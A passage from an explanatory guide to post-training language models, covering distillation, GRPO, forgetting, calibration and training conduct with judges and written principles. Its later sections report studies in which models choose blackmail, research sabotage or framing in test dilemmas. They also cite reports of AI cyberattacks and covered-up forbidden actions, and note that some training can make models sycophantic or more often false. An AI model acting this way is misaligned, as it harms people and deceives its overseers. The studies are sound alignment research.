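Merging and distillation also work well together. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged five vision-language specialists with equal weights and used the averaged model as the student for distillation. Before distillation, it scored 67.6 across five domains, compared with 58.1 for the original model. Fifty updates of distillation raised its score to 69.8, close to the 70.9 of the best specialist in each domain. The original model reached 66.5 after the same fifty updates, and needed 200 to match the averaged model's score before distillation. Averaging requires specialists trained from the same starting model. Xie and colleagues found that it works less well for small models and for specialists with overlapping skills. It recovered 99.0% of the specialists'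 gains on average with Qwen3-8B, but 87.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

A further training stage can take little compute once the model has most of the skills. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), combining the specialists took 550 GPU-hours and a later refinement stage took 35. Doubling the length of the main stage raised recovery to 94.0%, while refinement reached 97.0% with a small fraction of the extra compute.

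Trainers should also check how many tokens each skill contributes, because equal numbers of prompts can produce very unequal numbers of tokens. Song and Zheng cite a case in which instruction following had about a fifth of the prompts but 1% of the scored tokens, because its responses were much shorter than those in mathematics and coding.

### The order of stages

Sometimes the scarce resource is neither labor nor computing but problems with a reliable answer. The obvious use for them is to train the student directly. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, argue for spending them on a larger model first, since it solves more of the problems and therefore learns more from right-or-wrong rewards. Their procedure has four stages:

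1. Train the teacher with GRPO on the checked problems.
2. Let the teacher write responses, and train the student to match its probabilities on them with forward KL.
3. Switch to the student's own rollouts and reverse KL.
4. If some checked problems remain unused, train the student on them with GRPO.

The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first three stages and for versions with one stage missing.

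| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student alone | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Without stage 1 (untrained teacher) | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Without stage 2 (on-policy only) | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Without stage 3 (teacher's text only) | 76.0 | 22.4 |

Size alone did not make a good teacher. Using the 8B model as a teacher without first training it with reinforcement learning was a worse use of effort than training the student directly, and a 14B teacher showed the same pattern. After reinforcement learning, the 14B teacher scored slightly higher than the 8B teacher on MATH, but its student scored slightly lower, at 78.6%. Sang and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest teacher that clearly outperforms the student.

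The ranking also held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 59.8% on MATH after direct GRPO, 55.4% after learning from the untrained teacher and 62.1% after learning from the trained one. On two coding tests, learning from the trained teacher gave scores 3.3 and 3.8 points higher than direct GRPO.

Stage 4 can still help. When the researchers held back half of the problems for this stage, the student rose from 75.4% to 78.5% on MATH. The same number of updates on problems the student had already seen gave only 75.7%. But using all the problems for the teacher did slightly better, at 79.3%.

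These comparisons fix the number of checked problems, not the amount of computing. Processing a token takes 4.7 times as many FLOPs on the 8B teacher as on the 1.7B student, and distillation adds more computing. The procedure makes sense when checked problems are expensive and computing is cheap. The stage 3 result is also worth revisiting given Xie and colleagues' work, since filtering the teacher's text and tuning that stage separately might close some of the 3.3-point gap.

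The order also matters for a student that gets both kinds of signal. Song and Zheng describe a study in which distillation followed by GRPO beat doing both at once on logic tasks, though the advantage was smaller or absent in mathematics. A plausible reason is that the student needs to learn the teacher's methods before a reward can select among them.

#### Current pipelines

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the specialist approach on a large scale. DeepSeek trained separate models for different domains with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled more than ten of them into one student. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences,

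L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ qᵢ)

where qᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ its importance.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it found scores for single tokens too noisy and often unstable. To make this practical, it stores each teacher's last internal state for every token, and the teacher's final layer rebuilds the probabilities from that state when they are needed. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one final layer needs to be in a processor's memory at a time. Song and Zheng note that the report gives no separate figure for the time these measures save.

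Other developers make different compromises. *Motif 3* (2026) starts from a general instruction-tuned model and uses seven specialists, but scores only the tokens the student wrote and turns off the answer checks during distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. Dedicated machines keep one teacher on the processors and swap in the others from ordinary memory. Comparing full distributions would take about 26 gigabytes for a single small batch.

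*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers chose distillation because they could not find a good balance of subjects for one mixed reinforcement learning run. The distillation stage was short, with 100 updates on 512 rollouts each. Some developers skip rollouts at this stage and fine-tune on the specialists' text instead. Xie and colleagues list MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash as models trained this way, and GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those that use on-policy distillation to combine specialists.

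### Choosing a method

The table is organized by the resources a trainer already has. Someone with several of them can start with the row for which they have the most data and use the others later.

| Available | First step | If that levels off | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Instruction tuning | Self-distillation with the demonstration as a hint | Writing |
| Comparisons | DPO, starting from an instruction-tuned model | New comparisons of the current student's responses, or a reward model with reinforcement learning | Labeling |
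| Checkable answers | Fine-tuning on the student's own correct attempts | GRPO, on a larger teacher first if problems are scarce | Rollouts |
| A stronger open model | Fine-tuning on its filtered responses | On-policy distillation | Generating text once, then rollouts |
| None of these | A small test set, then a trial of self-distillation on majority answers | Buying the labels that the test shows are needed | Evaluation |

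For on-policy distillation, the row for a stronger model assumes that the teacher reasons similarly to the student and has something new to teach it, which are the conditions Li and colleagues give. Another advantage of fine-tuning on a teacher's text is that the two models don't need to share a vocabulary.

Suppose a company building an engineering tutor wants an 8B model to solve engineering problems. It has 3,000 problems with known answers and an open 32B model with the same vocabulary. It sets 500 problems aside for testing and finds that the 8B model solves 30% of them and the 32B model solves 60%.

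The larger model writes four solutions to each of the other 2,500 problems, and an answer check keeps about 6,000 of the 10,000. Generating all 10,000 at 4,000 tokens each takes 2.6×10¹⁸ FLOPs, and fine-tuning the student on the kept solutions for three passes takes 3.5×10¹⁸. If the student still trails its teacher, 50 steps of on-policy distillation, with 256 rollouts per step, take another 6.6×10¹⁸. If the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens doesn't rise in the first few steps, the company can stop early, having used little of that compute.

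Now suppose the larger model had solved only 35%. The student would learn little from it, so the company could train the larger model first, as Sang and colleagues did. With 300 steps of 512 rollouts each, GRPO would take 1.6×10²⁰ FLOPs on the 32B model, about four times the 3.9×10¹⁹ it would take on the student. The gain from this extra step in their experiment was 3.4 points on MATH. If the company can write more problems cheaply, training the student directly is the better choice.

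**A letter-writing assistant.** A housing association wants an 8B model to draft replies to tenants. It has 4,000 past replies that its staff consider good, but no program can check a reply, and no open model writes in the association's style. The first row of the table applies, so the association fine-tunes the 8B model on those 4,000 replies.

Staff then compare pairs of drafts from the tuned student. At an assumed $3 each, 4,000 comparisons cost $12,000. With 400 tokens per draft, one pass of DPO takes about 2×10¹⁷ FLOPs, or under nine minutes on a processor sustaining 4×10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. Saving on so little computing would be pointless, so the association should spend any remaining money on a second round of comparisons, using drafts from the updated student, and on having staff who did none of the labeling judge the result.

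## What the trained model keeps and loses

A model can improve on the trained task while getting worse in other ways. Developers should test it before and after training on new problems of the same kind, on other domains and on skills it already had. Both times, they should also check how varied its solutions are and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### New problems and changed rules

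SDPO's failure on new coding problems shows why the test needs problems that are absent from training. These problems should also range in difficulty. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), GRPO scored about 6 points higher on GSM8K than fine-tuning on filtered samples, but on harder problems its accuracy was indistinguishable from the baseline's.

A stricter test changes the rules of the task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. Other tests changed the cards' color or the city to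 be navigated. Reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal compute. The table shows accuracy in percent, measured per step for the navigation test with new directions.

| Changed condition | Before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
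| Directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card color, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The fine-tuned model's score of 1.3% suggests that it kept answering in compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. But the experiments don't fully support the paper's title. Without initial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning failed on the card game because the base model didn't follow instructions, and it couldn't fix a checkpoint that had already overfitted. The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. At equal compute, accuracy under the new card values rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.5 points with one.

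*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the generalization gap to the training data and proposes narrowing it by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning can outperform models trained with reinforcement learning. The claim that fine-tuning memorizes is therefore a reasonable warning about narrow demonstrations, but it doesn't hold for all fine-tuning.

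### Other domains

On-policy training often does less damage outside the trained domain, but it doesn't always prevent it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student learned to behave as if it had a safety prompt that only its teacher could see. Training on the student's own text preserved its accuracy on medical questions, leaving it about 4 points higher than training on fixed text did. SDPO also trains on the student's own text, but it lowered scores in other domains where GRPO did not.

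The choice of validation problems can hide such losses. Song and Zheng describe a vision-language model that improved slightly on the type of input used in training but got worse on video. In another study they cite, whether the best-scoring methods also transferred best depended on the validation set. Developers should therefore choose checkpoints using problems from every domain where they want to preserve performance.

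### Earlier skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, they compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and six benchmarks of earlier skills, including MMLU, IFEval and coding. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss of the old ones. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing earlier skills, and the loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics.

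The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. Developers can measure this KL divergence during training without data from the old tasks.

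A short derivation shows why training on the student's own successes keeps it close to the original. Let P be the original model's chance of a right answer, and let q* be its distribution restricted to right answers, so that q*(y) = π₀(y)/P. For any policy q that always answers correctly,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ q*) − ln P

The smallest possible distance is −ln P, when q equals q*. If the student solves the pencil problem a quarter of the time, this distance is 1.39 nats. A student that learns to reproduce one demonstration it would have written once in 1,000 attempts moves 6.9 nats. This derivation uses the opposite KL direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the image experiment the two directions predicted it almost equally well.

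Negative weights did not cause the difference. On the chemistry questions, on-policy training on right answers alone preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method with negative examples caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning. The training data also doesn't have to come from the current student to limit forgetting. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *MixSD* (2026) gives similar evidence from language models. To teach new facts, it builds training text by mixing tokens the original model produces when the fact is in its prompt with tokens it produces when the fact is absent. This preserved up to 100% of the model's other abilities, while standard fine-tuning preserved as little as 1%.

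*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate and less on whether the training text was on-policy. Its experiments varied these two factors and the direction of the KL loss independently, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The result fits the idea that moving away from the original model causes forgetting, since a higher learning rate can move a model further. But the learning rate alone can't explain the gap between methods in *RL's Razor*, which compared each method at its best settings.

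Mixing old examples into the training data is a simple way to reduce forgetting. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), accuracy on an old coding task fell from 100% to 5.43% after plain fine-tuning, but only to 97.83% when the training data also included old examples. Accuracy on the new task was slightly higher with the old examples (93.80% versus 92.40%).

### Restoring skills in a company assistant

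Developers who start from a downloaded model usually don't have its original training data. Thinking Machines faced this problem when it trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about internal company documents. As a substitute, it had Qwen3-8B answer general chat prompts and mixed those answers with the documents. It then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model, using that model's own responses to the chat prompts and leaving out the documents.

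| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost instruction following. It also raised the knowledge score from 36% to 41%, although the teacher had never seen the documents. The student had probably learned more from them than it could express before its chat skills recovered. LoRA was a poor substitute because the model learned less from the documents and still lost instruction following. The experiment used one company's documents and one test of general behavior, so it doesn't show whether other skills also recovered.

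Every mix of documents and chat lowered the IFEval score, even when all the data was chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself. Qwen3-32B showed the same decline after fine-tuning on its own unfiltered responses. When a model trains on its own samples, the average gradient is zero at the start, but each batch over-represents some tokens and under-represents others. If the student gives 29 a probability of 0.2 in the pencil problem, a batch of eight samples contains no 29 about 17% of the time, and the update then makes 29 less likely. Once the model has changed, the stored samples are off-policy, and Thinking Machines suggests that errors then accumulate as they do with text the model didn't write.

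On-policy distillation avoids this noise because a token's weight is zero when the student and teacher assign it the same probability. If the student drifts, training on the fixed teacher's scores moves it back toward the teacher.

### Learning several things in sequence

To test whether self-distillation from demonstrations (SDFT) preserves earlier skills, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model in sequence on tool use, science and medical questions. The model learned each skill and largely kept the others, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its score on each skill dropped once training on the next one began. According to Song and Zheng, some earlier abilities still declined under SDFT.

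For isolated facts, good fine-tuning data can matter more than on-policy training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen.

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
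|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

On-policy distillation did better than distillation on the teacher's text, as *RL's Razor* would suggest. But fine-tuning on varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact, beat both. The comparison somewhat favored fine-tuning, because its examples came from Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, while the distillation teacher was the current Qwen student with the fact in its prompt. That teacher had already been through all the earlier updates, so it may have passed on the damage they caused.

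In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model later answered 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact if it had learned the other ten from varied examples, and 8 to 9% if it had learned them from repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

Forgotten facts often remained partly in the model. When the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. In about two-thirds of these wrong answers, the model gave the newest fact instead. O'Neill and colleagues note that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, so smaller updates may explain part of the advantage of varied examples.

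### Variety of solutions

The score pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is almost 100%. The difference matters when a program can pick out a correct attempt, or when the model will be trained further with reinforcement learning, which requires occasional successes to reinforce.

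*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with SDPO-style training on four sets of science questions. The self-teacher received one of the student's correct responses, or the trainer averaged the losses from three teachers that each received a different correct response.

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
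|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, one response | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, three responses | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation, one response | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation, three responses | 68.7 | 75.3 |

These were multiple-choice questions, so part of GRPO's lead on pass@16 may come from more varied guessing. With four options, random guesses would include the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Guessing is less of a concern in a second experiment, in which Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through a graph. The self-distilled model did well on familiar graphs but used the fewest kinds of route, and it failed on graphs that required the less obvious ones. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from another model did not help.

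Suppose a student has two correct ways to solve the pencil problem, multiplying 3 by 12 or adding 12 three times, and multiplies four times as often as it adds. With a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty, the ideal ratio stays at 4 to 1. In self-distillation, the teacher's example shows multiplication 80% of the time. Suppose the teacher favors multiplication 9 to 1 after an example of multiplication, and addition 3 to 2 after an example of addition. The student that best matches the teacher across both kinds of example under reverse KL has a ratio of 9^0.8 × (2/3)^0.2, or about 5.3 to 1, so the more common method becomes even more common.

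Evidence from other settings is mixed. On GSM8K, *What pass@k Cannot Measure* reports that GRPO reduced variety while fine-tuning on filtered samples increased it. This contradicts the mathematical model in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), which predicts that STaR's filter leads to a single correct solution, while GRPO preserves the ratios among correct solutions apart from random drift. Pass@8 and pass@32 showed no clear difference between the methods in the GSM8K experiment, probably because nearly every problem was solvable within that many attempts. Song and Zheng cite another study in which on-policy distillation's lead on pass@k grew with more attempts in some comparisons and reversed in others.

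The apparent loss of variety also depends on how variety is measured. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) found that SDPO left the variety of words within each program almost unchanged. But Adhinarta and colleagues counted structurally different programs among eight attempts at each training problem and found fewer with SDPO than with GRPO. Entropy can also be a misleading measure. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that next-token entropy was higher after self-distillation than after GRPO, even though pass@16 was lower. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, therefore recommends reporting pass@k alongside average accuracy.

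### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To test this, evaluators have the model give a percentage confidence with each answer, group answers with similar percentages and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence on 100 answers and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Counting hedging phrases doesn't measure calibration, because a model can hedge equally often on right and wrong answers.

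Self-distillation can cause overconfidence because the teacher's prompt contains the answer. Given the answer 29, the teacher may give a high probability to "I am 99% sure", and the student learns to write this without having the answer. Song and Zheng describe a remedy, CaOPD, which replaces the stated confidence with the student's measured success rate, both in the response that the teacher scores and in the teacher's prompt. If two of eight attempts at the pencil problem succeed, the stated confidence becomes 25%. CaOPD improved calibration without lowering accuracy. The success rates can come from rollouts that SDPO generates anyway, but the confidence must appear in the response in a form that a program can find.

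## Training conduct where no answer can be checked

Most of the evidence for filtered rationales and on-policy distillation comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check answers. RLHF began with the problem of how an assistant should behave, where no program can check whether a refusal was warranted, a reply was candid or advice showed good judgment.

Suppose a pupil asks a model to solve the pencil problem, then to write a note telling the teacher that the pupil did it alone. A program can check that the model's answer is 29, but it can't check how the model should handle the request for a note. The model might write the note, refuse, or offer one saying that the pupil had help. People can compare these replies, but their time is expensive and they often disagree. The alternative is to write down a rule, such as "do not help to deceive a third party", and have a language model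 apply it.

### A judge in place of the answer check

A judge is a language model that reads a request, a response and a rule, and decides whether the response follows the rule. It can replace the answer check in rationalization. The prompt then contains the rule instead of the answer, and the model trains on the responses the judge accepts. The judge's verdict is often wrong, unlike a comparison with a known number. Suppose 40% of the sampled responses break the rule, and the judge rejects 90% of those along with 10% of the good ones. It accepts 58% of the responses, and 7% of those break the rule. Requiring a second approval would cut that to 0.8% if the two verdicts' errors were independent. But a model asked twice tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real improvement is smaller.

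*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used written principles both to produce training text and to compare responses:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model criticizes its answer in light of a principle drawn from a list, the "constitution", and revises it. It repeats this several times with different principles.
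3. A pretrained model is fine-tuned on the revised answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each new request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

People wrote the principles but did not label any answer for harm. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than a similarly helpful one trained with ordinary RLHF. It was also less evasive, since it tended to explain its objections. But it could still be over-optimized, and with too much training it became preachy and added stock reassurances to its replies.

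### Deliberative alignment and STaR

In *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to models that reason before they answer. They generated the training text with a procedure very close to STaR's rationalization.

| Step | STaR with rationalization | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A pretrained model with worked examples | A reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data |
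| Text added to the prompt | The right answer, after a failed attempt | The safety policy for that kind of request, every time |
| What the model writes | A rationale and an answer | A rationale that refers to the policy, and a reply |
| Filter | Match with the known answer | A judge that has the policy in view |
| Removed before training | The answer | The policy |
| Training | Fine-tuning on everything kept | The same |
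| Next stage | Another round from the original model | Reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward |

An answer hint gives the model the conclusion, so the model only has to write reasoning that leads there. When the hint is a policy, the model still has to work out how it applies to the pupil's note. The same policy also applies to thousands of requests, so the student can learn to recall it, whereas the answer 29 is no use for any other problem.

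This filter is weaker than STaR's because the judge sometimes missed a violation, so Guan and colleagues had it score each response several times and used the lowest score. They report that their models resisted attempts to get around the policy better than earlier models did and refused fewer harmless requests. Training on plain English requests also carried over to encoded requests and other languages.

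### Training the judge on its own rationales

Because this kind of training depends on the judge, it makes sense to train the judge too. Mahan and colleagues train generative reward models by applying STaR's method to pairs of responses, using the choice in the preference data as the right answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for judges built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, and RewardBench is a separate test of judges.

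| Judge | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons first | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Trained to give the verdict alone | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales with the right verdict | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Trained with DPO on right and wrong rationales | 73.9 | 81.9 |

STaR's filter alone did not improve the judge here, as one would expect with only two options, because half of all guesses pass. Adding the rejected rationales as negative examples did improve it. The largest gain on new material was in RewardBench's safety category, where the DPO judge scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best judge without reasoning.

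A second set of judges, trained on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, showed that a judge can do well on data like its training data and poorly on other data. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, conventional reward models reached about 94% accuracy and the DPO judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Bradley–Terry model fell below chance, while the DPO judge scored 87.2%. Outside reasoning, the DPO judge scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

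Mahan and colleagues also tried rationalization, giving the model the correct verdict as a hint. Judges trained on the resulting justifications matched the DPO judge on familiar pairs but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that the justifications were too unlike what the judge would write unaided. Training on GPT-4's rationales led to the same weakness, and further rounds of training on the judge's own rationales fixed it.

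The paper presents its method as a way to match human preferences, but an AI produced UltraFeedback's labels. The 73.9% therefore measures how well the judge agrees with another model, not how well it would predict people's choices.

### Reasons or examples

Training can make a model behave well on a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

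| Training text | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the model declining an opportunity much like those in the test, but training on these examples barely helped. For the third row, the researchers sampled responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The model acted equally well in both sets of examples, but it put more effort into explaining why in the new set.

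The advice data looks little like the test, because a user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

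It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. As the last step in producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so advice alone did little. Rewriting can improve a response in many ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better answers.

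Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related runs the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that such documents also changed what a model learned afterwards. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had first been trained on.

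Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was much less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training text generalized well but much of it didn't, and they tested the successful text on older models with a finite set of scenarios. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. The later record is a reason to treat their success as a promising way to make training data, and to keep testing conduct in situations unlike those in training.

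### Dense signals for conduct

A judge's verdict covers a whole response, as a human comparison does. In 2026 several groups tried to score each token instead, using self-distillation with something other than a worked solution in the teacher's prompt.

#### The user's next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) add the user's next message to the teacher's prompt. Each token of the original response is then weighted by the usual log-ratio. If a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the words after "YES" receive negative weights. When the next message changes the subject, the weights stay close to zero.

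Token-weighted training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its IFEval score from 83.9 to 85.0. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The training was off-policy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Many of the users had been dissatisfied, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate bad answers, whereas the token weights can penalize them.

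The method can train the student to be sycophantic. Suppose the student correctly answers 29 and the user replies, "No, it's 28." With that reply in its prompt, the teacher might lower the probability of 29 from 0.95 to 0.4. The token then gets a weight of −0.87, which pushes the student away from the correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that their signal increases the satisfaction of the user in the conversation, but a false answer may satisfy that user. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

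#### Written criteria

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a checklist for each prompt. Their employer, Scale AI, sells training data, including material of this kind. Across four Qwen models, the method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.9 on science. GRPO with a judge that scored answers against the same checklists gained 5.9 and 4.5, but it needed 16 rollouts per prompt instead of one and over a million calls to the judge in each domain. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better on science, scoring 39.2 against 35.9 on the main test.

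A teacher model's medical score rose by about 45 points when its prompt included the checklist, but training passed only about a fifth of that gain to the student. Measuring the teacher's gain before training is still useful, because if the checklist doesn't improve the teacher's score, training has no gain to pass on.

A high checklist score also doesn't guarantee honesty. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the factual claims in answers from one of the Qwen models. Before training, 30.5% of the claims were false. That share rose to 45.1% after GRPO, which also more than doubled the number of claims in the answers, and to 35.1% after self-distillation. Neither method had a signal for truth, and GRPO's longer answers gave the model more chances to be wrong.

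#### Density against on-policy text

Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) examines which property of self-distillation matters for conduct. Baseten sells services for running and training models, so it has a commercial interest in post-training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on safety questions and gave a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution only to the teacher or judge. They then tested whether the trained model would object to 50 questions that make no sense, and also gave it 50 similar questions rewritten to make sense.

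Only self-distillation on the student's own text made the model object more often, and it did not make the model refuse the sensible questions. Neither GRPO with a judge nor self-distillation on the teacher's text helped. Baseten concludes that the training signal must be dense and the text on-policy. But the result comes from one small model, and with 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

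Independent evidence comes from *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, an Apple paper in which Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians.

| Training | Text | Signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.169 |
| Fine-tuning on answers written with the checklist in view | Off-policy | Every token | 0.169 |
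| GRPO with a judge | On-policy | Whole response | 0.193 |
| Self-distillation from a reference answer | On-policy | Every token | 0.159–0.172 |
| Self-distillation from the checklist | On-policy | Every token | 0.203–0.215 |

The pattern matches Baseten's, apart from GRPO's small gain. However, the fourth row shows that a dense signal on the student's own text was useless when the teacher was given a reference answer. A reference makes its own wording very probable but gives little information about a different reply that may be just as good. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also found that on-policy text improved Qwen3-8B's scores on two medical tests, by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

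These tests cover medical answers, and their checklists of what a good answer should mention are closer to an answer key than to a principle such as honesty. The tests don't confirm that a constitution taught through safety questions improves a model's response to nonsense. Other results suggest that training text doesn't have to be on-policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved their models with other models' responses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on text sampled with instructions in the prompt changed the model's conduct far more than training on text it wrote without them.

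#### Refusals

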